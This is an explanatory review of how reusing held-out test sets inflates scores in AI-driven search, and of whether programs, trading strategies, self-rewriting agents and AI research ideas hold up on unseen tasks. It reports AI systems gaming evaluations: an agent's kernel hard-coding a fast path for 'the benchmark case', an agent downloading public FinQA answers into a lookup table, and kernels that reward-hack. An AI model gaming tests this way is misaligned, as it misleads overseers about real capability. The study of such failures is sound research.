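A search that reuses a held-out set can inflate its score less if it can't guess the test cases. When the cases come from a short public list, such as the few standard settings of an encryption scheme, a program can include a special branch for each. When the size of an input could be any of 100,000 values, a branch for one size will almost never run. Gallego proves that programs gain very little from singling out individual values in that situation. The proof doesn't cover programs that branch on ranges, such as all inputs below a certain size. In a simulation, that kind of program inflated its score on a large, evenly spread set of values nearly as much as the general theory allows.

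### Making test data last longer

One remedy is to put a program between the search and the holdout. Dwork and colleagues' program, Thresholdout, treats each candidate as follows.

1. It computes the candidate's average score on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it has added some random noise, it returns the training score. The analyst could have worked that out alone, and learns only that the two roughly agree.
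3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

In the coin-flip simulation, this method removed the false 63% accuracy with a threshold of 0.04. When Dwork and colleagues repeated the simulation with 20 variables that were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. In theory, the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit grows more slowly than the square of the holdout's size.

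The proven guarantee requires many records even for a small search. For ten candidates, a tolerance of 0.1, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of one, the theorem's formula requires about a million. Dwork and colleagues didn't intend those settings for direct use, and their own experiment used less noise than the proof requires. An AI search could also exhaust the budget quickly, because each program that has memorized its training cases will score much worse on the holdout and use up one unit.

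A simpler approach is to return less information. SparseValidate, a second method from the same paper, answers only yes or no and limits how often the less common answer can occur. This saves data because an expected answer reveals little. For example, if a search of 200 rounds must stop after its fifth success, far fewer sequences of answers are possible, and the counting argument above requires about 1,400 cases instead of 7,100. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also restricts replies to yes or no, and proposes that scientists explore on other data, then use these replies to confirm hypotheses before publication. However, the search learns less from each test. An agent told only "no" has to use the training data to find out whether its program was slow on large inputs or crashed on small ones.

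Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for leaderboards. It compares each new entry with the entrant's best score so far. If the new score is better by at least a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score, so the entrant can't tell how far the new entry fell short. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with a margin of 0.01 an entrant can see only about a hundred new values, however many entries they submit. The coin-flip trick then fails, because the leaderboard just repeats the old score for most lists. With s submissions and n test cases, the error of the leaderboard's best score is at most a constant times (log s / n)^(1/3). When a leaderboard shows every score almost exactly, the error can grow as √(s/n), which is far worse for large s.

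The Ladder protects only the best score, so it gives no estimate for the other entries, and it hides real improvements smaller than the margin. It also assumes that each person has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. An AI search with eight workers that share results but use separate Ladders is equivalent to one person with eight accounts.

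Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest about photo quality, using the Ladder in place of the usual scoring. The rankings of the 1,785 usable submissions barely changed. Because the contest had little overfitting in the first place, this is evidence that the Ladder does no harm. Their evidence that it prevents overfitting comes from the theory and the coin-flip attack.

Fresh data avoid this problem. If the researcher saves them for the final candidate, about 150 cases are enough for a tolerance of 0.1 B, however many rounds the search ran. Testing each of ten candidates on its own fresh set, with the same overall guarantee, takes about 2,650 cases, five times as many as reusing one set for ten yes-or-no answers. The new cases also have to come from the same population as the old ones, which can be hard to arrange.

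### Scoring outside the agent's control

The bound assumes that the scores are correct. When an AI agent writes its own scoring code, the scores can be wrong as early as the first round.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that entered a contest to predict which of two chatbots' answers people preferred, or whether they called it a tie. The agent's code stored the true outcomes as text but listed the permitted outcomes as the numbers 0, 1 and 2, so the library function that computed the error found no matches and returned 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions. The search therefore ranked an ordinary model as the best candidate, and no later candidate could beat its score. Fresh data wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because the same code would have returned 0.0 on them too.

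AIRA2 is a system from Meta in which several AI agents work on a machine learning problem in parallel, combining and revising each other's programs. Its scoring procedure, Hidden Consistent Evaluation, splits the labeled data once, before the search begins. The agents can see 80% of the data. Another 10% supplies the score that guides the search, and the last 10% is used only to choose the final program after the search ends. The agents never see the labels in either of the smaller parts. They submit each program to a separate process, which runs it and returns a score.

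Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested this on 30 old Kaggle contests, running each three times and calculating where the results would have ranked among the human entrants. With the procedure, the average entry beat about 72% of the field after 24 hours and 76% after 72 hours. Without it, the agents scored their own work on data splits they chose, and the average entry beat 57% after 24 hours and 56% after 72. The standard errors are about 4 points. Earlier researchers had seen the same stagnation or decline in long searches and attributed it to overfitting.

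The two versions differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from hiding the labels and how much from keeping the split fixed or scoring elsewhere. Choosing the final program on the untouched 10% seems to have mattered little, since choosing it by the score that had guided the search worked almost as well. Results on the real test data kept improving either way. If the agents had been overfitting the search data, choosing on the untouched data should have produced noticeably better programs. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy and inconsistent scoring caused the earlier declines, but add that real overfitting may still appear as agents get more computing power.

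The procedure requires setting aside a fifth of the labeled data, and someone has to prepare the splits for each problem. It also can't stop an agent from finding the answers elsewhere. On a second benchmark of 20 research tasks, AIRA2 beat the best recorded result on 11, but when the researchers read the code, they found clean methods in only 6. On FinQA, a set of questions about company finances, the agent had downloaded the public answers and built a table to look them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a previous best of 0.78.

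### Why has reuse done so little harm?

If reuse were as harmful in practice as in theory, the most popular test sets in machine learning should have become useless long ago. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked two collections of labeled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, on which researchers had competed for almost a decade. They built new test sets, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran dozens of published models on them.

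Every model did worse on the new test sets, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, far more than chance could explain. Reuse of the old test sets probably didn't cause the drop. Researchers had built the later models after more rounds of tuning on those sets, so overfitting should have hurt those models most, but they lost the least. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet, and the models ranked in almost the same order on the old and new test sets.

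Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest images from their pool, models scored almost the same as on the original ImageNet test set. So a careful attempt to copy a test set changed the scores by more than ten points, while years of reuse had no effect they could detect. Their argument is indirect, because a new set of images can't fully separate the effect of reuse from that of a change in difficulty.

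Kaggle contests provide a cleaner test because their organizers usually split the test data at random into a public part, used for the leaderboard during the contest, and a private part, used to decide the winner. The two parts are then equally hard, so any systematic gap between scores on them must come from reuse. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared these scores in 120 contests (*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, 2019) and found little or no sign of overfitting. Even among the best entries, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets, in one case 90 public examples, or a split that wasn't random.

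One of the larger contests, on speech recognition, had 24,263 submissions and a public test set of 3,171 recordings. Even if each submission had returned only one bit, the formula would give an r of about 1.6 B, which is too large to guarantee anything about the gap. Yet among the top tenth of entries, public and private accuracy stayed within about a percentage point of each other, with private accuracy higher. The theorem still holds because r is only an upper limit on the gap, but r did not indicate how large the gap would be.

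One reason, Blum and Hardt suggest, is that people who look at a test score only to see whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect running the Ladder on themselves. Another is that most entrants submit standard models trained on the training data. Changing a setting in such a model shifts thousands of predictions together, so it is a poor way to fit particular test cases. Roelofs and colleagues cite related theoretical work, including a finding that test sets last longer when the competing models resemble each other. Kaggle entrants also know that the private scores decide the prizes, which gives them a reason to distrust small gains on the public leaderboard.

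### Does this carry over to AI search?

AIRA2 wrote free-form programs for up to three days, and its scores held up about as well as those of human entrants. But its programs mostly trained models on data, as human entries do, and it worked on the same kind of contest. At least in that setting, replacing people with AI agents doesn't seem to have made reusing a held-out set much more harmful.

In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, 30% of the winning programs lost their advantage in held-out tests. The searches that produced them lacked nearly every feature that protected Kaggle. They used three test configurations instead of thousands of examples, the feedback scored each configuration separately, and the programs could check which configuration they were running on. Hu and Tang studied self-rewriting instructions, which fall somewhere between these two cases, and found that scores were far more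 inflated on 16 test items than on 256.

The contrast suggests that the danger comes from small test sets, itemized feedback and candidates that can recognize individual test cases more than from AI itself. Recognizing a test case is easy in code, because a program needs only one line to treat one photograph differently from all the others, whereas a neural network would have to learn to do so.

AI search also removes some of the ordinary limits on reuse. People get tired or run out of ideas, and Kaggle restricts how often each entrant can submit. An automated loop can run all night, and some experiments, including Anthropic's April 2026 study of AI agents doing research, have allowed unlimited submissions. Most loops also select whatever scores highest, whereas an entrant who expects a private test at the end has a reason to be cautious about high scores.

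A test set may have leaked before the search begins. Many winning Kaggle solutions are public, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues point out that the language models behind their agents may have been trained on them. In that case, a longer search may just give the models more chances to recall a known solution. Testing on the untouched 10% of the data can't detect this, because a recalled solution to the same contest would do well there too.

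## Do programs and agents found by automated search work on tasks the search never saw?

Kaggle's private test data come from the same source as its public data, so a program can do well on both and still fail elsewhere. Three studies from August and September 2026 tested programs and agents found by AI search under conditions that differed more from those of the search. One ran fast programs on settings that the search hadn't measured, one tested trading strategies on later years, and one gave self-rewriting agents new kinds of problems. Most of the programs and agents kept at least part of their advantage, but the best trading strategy lost nearly all of it.

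### Fast programs for graphics processors

A graphics processor runs one small program, called a kernel, on thousands of pieces of data at once. For *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego asked three language models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) to speed up kernels in 22 tasks. Ten of the tasks were scientific calculations, such as simulating a fluid or the gravity between stars, and twelve came from cryptography.

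Each search measured every new version of a program on three settings and kept the best one so far. After the last round, Gallego ran the remaining program on a fourth setting that the search had not used. This setting could have a different problem size, kind of arithmetic or data pattern. The programs received these details only when they ran, and the instructions required them to work for any values.

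The models completed 65 searches. In 53 of them, the final program was at least 5% faster than the starting program on the measured settings. In 37 of those 53, it was also at least 5% faster on the hidden setting. The other 16, or 30%, failed to transfer. The 95% interval for that rate, calculated with a standard formula, is about 19 to 44%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula assumes the 53 results are independent and up to three of them came from the same task.

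The table sorts the 16 failures by cause. Speeds are multiples of the starting program's speed.

| Why the gain didn't transfer | Programs | Example: measured settings | Example: hidden setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special treatment of the measured settings | 9 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Mistakes in code that the search never ran | 2 | 36.5 | wrong output |
| A method that suited only the measured data or sizes | 3 | 6.87 | 1.02 |
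| No room for improvement on the hidden setting | 2 | 1.26 | 1.00 |

The nine programs in the first row resemble the sorting program with extra code for three list lengths. One task was a step in a cryptographic proof that combines several tables of numbers, and all three measured settings had two tables. In the fourth round, Opus added a hand-tuned path for exactly two tables, which it described as "the benchmark case", and left a slower general path for any other number. The final program was 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured settings. On the hidden setting, which had three tables and different arithmetic, it ran at 0.90 times the original speed. The task description prohibited fixing such values in advance. Opus's program literally complied with this rule, because it read the number of tables at run time and then chose a path.

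The wrong output in the second row came from a task with two kinds of arithmetic, of which the search measured only one. Gemini's code for the other kind contained a wrong constant. GPT-5.5 used the right constant on the same task, and its program was 46 times as fast as the original on the measured settings and 27 times as fast on the hidden one. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) had already described the other case of wrong output, in which Opus wrote versions of a statistical sampling program for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions. Its program used the 32-dimension version for any other number of dimensions, and that version failed the correctness check on the hidden setting of 24 dimensions. Gemini's and GPT-5.5's programs for this task were more than 17 times as fast as the original on that hidden setting.

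In the third row, the program had to sort points into buckets. The measured data filled the buckets evenly, but in the hidden data one bucket received about 38% of the points. Gemini's program assigned each bucket to one worker, so the other workers had to wait for the one with the fullest bucket. In the last row, the program simulated a wave, and neither program had a flaw. The starting program already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit on the hidden setting, so no program could have been 5% faster.

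Most of the failures were mild. Twelve of the 16 programs ran at 0.88 to 1.02 times the original speed on the hidden setting, so users would have lost the promised gain but little else. Apart from the two with wrong output, only two programs slowed down severely. One of them contained no special case, so someone reading the code for suspicious branches wouldn't have found the problem. Opus had rewritten a shared routine to use a small lookup table, which helped when each thread (one of the processor's parallel workers) used the routine three times. In the hidden setting each thread used it 15 times, the tables no longer fit in the fastest memory, and the program ran at 0.34 times the original speed.

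The successes also varied in how much of the speedup carried over. Among the 19 cryptography wins that transferred without help from the task description, nine gained at least as much on the hidden setting as on the measured ones. Opus's program for arithmetic on elliptic curves was 2.70 times as fast as the original on the measured settings and 2.71 times as fast on a hidden curve. But the speedup of another Opus program fell from 44 times to 4.8 times, and that of a third fell from 8.36 to 1.18. Both still count as transfers because they passed the 5% mark.

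All the searches ran on one type of chip, an Apple M1 Pro, with one search per model and task. Gallego later repeated three of Opus's searches. The first gave almost the same result, the second again produced a program that ran at 0.89 times the original speed on the hidden setting, but for a different reason, and the third found no improvement. So which programs failed was partly a matter of chance. The causes in the table are also judgments. An AI model assigned them under written rules, the study's author reviewed them, and a second AI grader agreed on 15 of 21 cases.

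### When the task description names the hidden setting

Three of the cryptography task descriptions named the hidden setting by mistake. In four searches on those tasks, the winning program contained code written for that setting, and all four programs passed the hidden test. The 37 transfers include these four, but their success shows little beyond the model's ability to use the description.

To test the disclosure's effect, Gallego reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the hidden setting named in the description and once without. Four of the nine winning programs had special code for the setting when it was named. Without the disclosure, the same four combinations of model and task produced no such code, though GPT-5.5 now added special code for a size it could have known from a public standard. The number of programs that passed the hidden test barely changed, from seven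 to eight of nine.

The one apparent exception was GPT-5.5 on a task from post-quantum encryption. On the hidden setting, its program ran at 2.31 times the original's speed with the disclosure and 0.68 times without it. Gallego interprets this as the disclosure concealing a failure. But the other two models changed in the opposite direction on the same task. With the disclosure, Opus's program gave wrong output and Gemini's ran at about half the original's speed. Without it, both ran at more than twice the original's speed. Each condition had only one run, so chance differences between searches could explain all three changes. The evidence that disclosure leads models to write special code is stronger than the evidence that it raises scores.

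### Trading strategies in later years

Anyone with old price data can test thousands of trading strategies and report the best one, so financial researchers developed statistics to correct for this long before language models existed. In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) applied these statistics to strategies that language models had put together.

Traders usually score a strategy by its *Sharpe ratio*, which is its average annual return divided by the annual standard deviation of its returns. (Many versions first subtract the return on a safe asset.) A strategy that earns 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. With n years of data, the ratio's standard error is roughly 1/√n. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.6 therefore needs about 11 years of data before its expected score is two standard errors above zero.

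The *deflated Sharpe ratio* corrects for the number of strategies tried. It starts from a threshold,

S₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) z(1 − 1/N) + γ z(1 − 1/(eN))],

where N is the number of strategies, V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the curve below it. The part in square brackets approximates κ(N) from the formula for the winner's luck, so S₀ is roughly the best score to expect from N strategies with no real advantage. The deflated Sharpe ratio is the probability that a strategy whose true ratio equals S₀ would score no higher than the observed winner, with an adjustment for lopsided or extreme returns. Gencay required at least 0.95.

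In the main experiment, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, created 100 strategies for trading shares of large US companies. It could use only approved building blocks, such as price trends and trading volumes, none of which contained information from the future. The system tested each valid strategy on prices from 2017 to 2021 and logged 102 trials in all.

The best strategy bet against recent price moves, considered unusual trading volume, and updated its choices monthly. Its Sharpe ratio for 2017 to 2021 was 1.69, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares. Five years of data give a standard error of about 0.45, so the ratio was nearly four standard errors above zero. That would be strong evidence if the model had tried only this strategy. For 102 trials, however, the threshold was 1.21. The ratio was only about 1.07 standard errors above that threshold, which gives a deflated Sharpe ratio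 of 0.86, below the required 0.95.

From 2022 to 2025, the strategy earned 4.7% in total, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.18, while holding all the shares earned 40.8%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.60. The 95% interval for the strategy's ratio runs from −0.80 to 1.14. Four years of data are too little to tell whether the strategy was worthless or fairly good, but they make a true ratio of 1.69 in that period unlikely.

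Another statistic, the *probability of backtest overfitting*, had shown no sign of a problem. It estimates how often the candidate that does best on part of the data does worse than the median candidate on the rest. Gencay's system calculated it as follows.

1. It divided the returns from 2017 to 2021 into 16 blocks.
2. For each of the 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks, it found the strategy that did best on those eight.
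3. It ranked that strategy against the others on the remaining eight blocks.
4. It counted how often the strategy fell in the bottom half.

The result was 0.01, so the winner almost always stayed in the top half. Gencay explains that the statistic compares candidates only with one another. Most of the other candidates lost money, so a strategy could outrank them without earning much. All 16 blocks came from 2017 to 2021, so the calculation couldn't reflect later changes in the market.

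The same statistic worked better in a second experiment, on 39 funds that held shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. It was 0.80 on data from 2007 to 2016, and the Sharpe ratio of the agent's best strategy fell from 0.37 on that data to −0.23 over the next nine years.

A low deflated Sharpe ratio doesn't mean that a strategy will fail either. Gencay ran five smaller searches on the company shares, with 18 trials each. The winning strategies had deflated ratios of only 0.15 to 0.29, yet all five made money from 2022 to 2025, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. That was about as good as holding the shares, and much better than the 1.69 strategy. The low deflated ratios meant only that the earlier data gave little reason to trust these strategies. Profit in later data can also be luck. In the second experiment, a portfolio with random weights earned 23% over nine years.

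None of these corrections detects when a strategy uses information from the future. As a check, Gencay planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the earlier period and 51.5 in the later one, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 1.00. Holding out the later data didn't reveal the error because the strategy used next-day returns in that period too.

No strategy from the agents' searches passed, including the best of another hundred proposals by Claude Sonnet 5, which fell from 0.44 to −0.33. The study used a current list of companies, which omits most of those that disappeared during the study period and so probably makes the strategies look better than they are. But the agents could use only prices and volumes, and a newer model with access to news or company accounts might find something better.

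### Agents that rewrite themselves

An AI research agent has to work on problems that its developers never saw. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites an agent's code while keeping the underlying language model the same. This code controls which ideas the agent pursues, what each prompt includes and which solution the agent submits.

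AIDE² runs one search inside another. In the inner search, an agent works on a set of programming problems with a fixed budget. It sees a public score for each attempt and submits one solution per problem. The system then scores these solutions on private data the agent never sees, and the average is the agent's grade. In the outer search, a second agent reads the grades, rewrites the first agent's code and has the new version graded the same way. The system keeps a rewrite only if it improves on the best grade so far.

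An agent that had only become better at raising public scores would therefore gain nothing. The separation mattered in practice, since about a quarter of the rewrites that the system graded and rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that people at Weco AI had developed over two years scored 0.749. But the private data served as a validation set for the agents, so the winner's grade is probably somewhat too high. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested four agents on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search: the starting agent, the best agent after 47 rewrites, the final agent, which came from the 85th rewrite, and Weco's human-developed agent.

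| Benchmark | Starting agent | Rewrite 47 | Rewrite 85 | Weco's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (ALE-Bench, rating) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| Kaggle contests (MLE-Bench, average percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Machine learning research code (FML-Bench, % improvement) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Weather forecasting (based on WeatherBench 2, gain in forecast skill) | 0.26 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.40 |

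Both rewritten agents beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks. Rewrite 47 scored higher than rewrite 85 on two of them and lower on the other two. The difference between the two rewrites is clearly larger than the measurement error only on programming contests, so the later rewrites may have added little on the other three benchmarks. On the research code, both rewritten agents and Weco's own agent were effectively tied.

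Weather forecasting was the test furthest from the search, which included nothing like it. The agents had to improve the core of a physics-based forecasting program. Each of the two rewritten agents found the same family of changes to the program's numerical methods in all three runs. The starting agent and Weco's agent each found a comparable solution in at most one run, so the rewritten agents were more reliable but not capable of a better result. This is a single task with three runs per agent, and its scores measure improvement over the original program, not how the forecasts compare with the best available.

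The gains partly carried over to other language models. During the search, the inner agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The final agent also beat the starting agent on programming contests when both used GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5. On Kaggle contests with Fable 5, the difference was within measurement error.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, which the search hadn't tried to reduce. The agents sped up kernels while seeing only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train neural networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it had appeared more than 2% faster in isolation but then crashed in training or kept less than half of its speedup. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for Weco's agent. With 38 combinations of kernel and training program, these rates correspond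 to 21, 12 and 15 cases, so the final agent had only three fewer cases than Weco's. The definition also includes kernels that failed to transfer without exploiting the test.

The researchers couldn't identify which rewrites caused the decline. One possible cause is an added instruction telling the model to write robust solutions because hidden data would decide the score. Another new rule, meant to prevent the agent from choosing lucky solutions, never changed which solution it chose. The final agent also contains a patch for one task's faulty scoring script, which had marked every test case as failed whenever one crashed. The repair was legitimate, but it may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

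Weco has a commercial interest in these results because it makes research agents, and the main point of comparison was its own production agent. Other researchers created three of the outside benchmarks, which limits the company's influence over those tests. Srikanth and colleagues built the weather task themselves, based on another group's benchmark, and chose how to score it. The results don't support the idea that each improved agent is better at producing the next. In three runs each, the outer search reached an average grade of 0.780 with rewrite 47 running it and 0.782 with Weco's agent.

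### Can the skill of improving agents transfer?

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. In this system, each agent has one part that solves tasks and another that rewrites the whole agent, including itself. On test tasks that the search hadn't used, the median score over five runs rose from 0.084 to 0.267 in coding, from 0 to 0.710 in predicting which research papers a conference would accept, and from 0.060 to 0.372 in designing rewards for training a robot. The robot test also changed the goal. During the search, the agents designed rewards for walking forward, but in the test they had to make the robot raise its body as high as possible, which it does best by jumping.

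Part of the rise from 0 to 0.710 came from learning the required answer format, which the first agent scored 0 for not following. An existing paper-reviewing agent scored 0.630.

Zhang and colleagues then used agents from the paper and robot searches to develop agents for a new task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. With the rewriting part held fixed, the best new agents had a median score of 0.630 after 50 rounds, compared with 0 when the original rewriting part was used. Transferring only the rewriting part gave nearly the full benefit, while transferring only the task-solving part gave a score of 0.100. But when the system could keep revising its rewriting part for 200 rounds, a search from scratch reached 0.610 and one that started with the transferred agents reached 0.640, a difference that could easily be chance. The transfer seems to have sped up the search more than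 it improved the final result.

In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a wider range of tasks during the search helps. Their program, DiscoGen, can generate billions of tasks in which an agent writes part of a machine learning method, such as the rule for updating a network. The agent develops its method on some datasets. DiscoGen sets up the test on other datasets only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't find the test datasets in its files.

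In one experiment, a language model revised an agent's instructions 30 times, using 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. The researchers then tested the four resulting agents in areas of machine learning that the revisions hadn't covered. The agents' Elo ratings rose with the number of tasks, from 983 to 994, 1,000 and 1,024. A 41-point gap means the 30-task agent would win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons with the 1-task agent. The 95% intervals overlap, so the trend is only suggestive. It was clearer on new tasks from familiar areas, where the ratings rose from 965 to 1,067. Scores on the datasets that the agents could see while working showed no such trend.

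### Why did some searches transfer better than others?

Noise explains some of the lost gains, but not all of them. When Gallego repeated the timings for four tasks, the scores on three of them varied by less than 1%, while many of the programs had become several times faster. These gains were real in the settings measured, and where they disappeared, the change of setting was usually the cause. In the trading search, the threshold of 1.21 implies that the strategies' Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of about 0.48. Over five years, chance alone would give unrelated strategies with no advantage a standard deviation of about 0.45. Nearly all of the differences among the candidates could therefore have been luck, which would have left the search few real differences in quality to select on.

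Varying the tasks used in the search also seems to help, but only if they vary in the same respects as the later tasks. The cryptographic proof task had three problem sizes, but all of them used two tables, so a program that was slow with three could still score well. AIDE² graded every agent on machine learning, contest programming and the design of AI agents, so a trick that worked on only one kind of problem would raise an agent's score less. Goldie and colleagues ran the only direct experiment on variety, and its result is consistent with this pattern.

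The source of an improvement also helps predict whether it will work on new tasks. The final AIDE² agent pursued several approaches at once and used prompts that were up to about 50 times shorter than the starting agent's by the end of a run. Both changes should help in almost any long search. Opus's elliptic-curve program took the curve's details as inputs, so its faster method worked just as well on a new curve, whereas a pattern in share prices has no comparable reason to persist.

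The studies compared here differ in many ways, so the comparisons can't isolate any one cause. The design of a search also doesn't determine whether a particular program or agent will work on unseen tasks. Gemini and GPT-5.5 each produced a program more than 30 times as fast as the original when used in the same search on the task with two kinds of arithmetic. One of the programs gave wrong answers, but this showed up only in the hidden setting.

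## Do AI-made research ideas hold up when they are carried out elsewhere?

Someone has to turn a research idea into an experiment before anyone knows whether it works, whereas a program found by search can run on a new task unchanged. In many evaluations, experts or AI models rate the written idea without running the experiment, so the rating is a proxy for the result.

### Ratings before and after the work

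In a Stanford study, specialists in language technology rated research ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. On average, they rated the AI ideas as more novel. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 24 ideas from an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 from human experts. All the ideas were new ways to prompt language models, for example to reduce social bias or make answers more factual.

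Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea within them, without being told who had written it. They could change details of the experiment, such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers, who didn't know where the ideas came from either, scored the papers and the code. The table shows average scores out of 10.

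| Measure | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Once the ideas were carried out, scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures, and all four differences are statistically significant. The AI ideas lost their initial lead, but it is still unclear whether they ended up worse than the human ideas. With one average score per idea, none of the differences in final scores is significant. Several become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, but reviews of the same project aren't independent.

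The winner's luck is not a simple explanation for the fall, because nobody picked these ideas for their high ratings from the specialists. But the AI ideas had already been through an earlier selection. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that the AI system sampled many ideas and chose among them automatically, while each person contributed one. The system could judge the ideas only by how they read, because nobody had tried them.

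The reviewers' comments suggest a more direct cause. People who read only a proposal often said they expected the experiments to succeed. Reviewers of the finished projects could see that a method barely beat a simpler prompt or cost too much to run. They also noticed missing comparisons that hardly any proposal reviewers had mentioned. Ratings of the proposals were mostly poor predictors of ratings of the finished projects, and AI ideas rated more exciting at first tended to be rated less exciting afterwards.

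Changes made while carrying out the ideas explain little of the main result. AI and human ideas each needed about three changes, all to experimental details. Six AI ideas had called for people, often native speakers or other experts, to judge a model's output, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six projects didn't alter the main result.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now an old model, and prompting is a narrow field. Newer models seem to have a similar weakness, at least in their written proposals. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared proposals from six AI models with research papers published in 2026. In blind review, the proposals scored 20 points lower than the papers on expected success but only 4 points lower on presentation.

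Novelty ratings seem especially uninformative about results. Zhang and colleagues' survey cites MLRC-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning competitions, on which the novelty ratings of AI methods had a correlation of −0.06 with how well the methods worked. *HindSight* (2026) had AI systems generate 200 ideas from literature up to a cutoff date, then looked for matching papers published later. Ideas that an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to have a match, with a correlation of −0.29. This second result is harder to interpret, since a truly original idea may have no match because nobody else has thought of it.

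### Running the ideas automatically

Spending a hundred hours of expert work on each idea is too slow for systems that propose hundreds of ideas, so much of the same Stanford group automated the work in a follow-up, *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Their system turns a written idea into code, runs it and returns a score. Language models proposed ideas in up to ten rounds, using the results of earlier rounds.

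One task was to train a small model to solve mathematics problems. A standard training method reached 48.0% accuracy, the best idea, from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, reached 69.4%, and the best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. On the other task, the best idea cut the time needed to train a small language model to a fixed quality from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, though people competing on a public leaderboard had cut it to 2.1. Most of the value came from being able to discard failures, since the average idea from each of the three models tested scored below the standard method on the mathematics task.

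A gain of 21 points is too large to be explained by a lucky choice among several hundred ideas. But the reported score is the same validation score used to choose the winner, and it comes from one small model and one collection of problems. The researchers say they didn't test whether the ideas would help at a larger scale or on other data. Running an idea gives a measurement instead of a guess, but only for the environment that produced the idea.

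Even a small trial can add information to a judgment based only on reading and reasoning. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, gave a research agent a helper that predicts which of its candidate solutions deserve a full run. The agent's average score on a set of machine learning problems was 0.684 without the helper, 0.711 when the helper only read and reasoned about the candidates, and 0.729 when it could also run small pilot experiments.

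### One method at increasing distances

Anthropic has tested AI-generated ideas further from the setting that produced them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave a team of AI agents an open problem in AI safety called *weak-to-strong supervision*. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, using labels that contain human mistakes. Researchers can study a version of this problem now by using a small, weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and the researchers measure how far the stronger model surpasses the weak one.

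The score is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W).

W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong student's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and C is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels instead. If W is 60%, S is 75% and C is 80%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60), or 0.75. It would be 0 if the student only matched its teacher.

The agents worked on chat preferences, a task in which a model is given two answers and predicts which one people liked better. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the student had four billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, about 800 hours in total, for roughly $18,000. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

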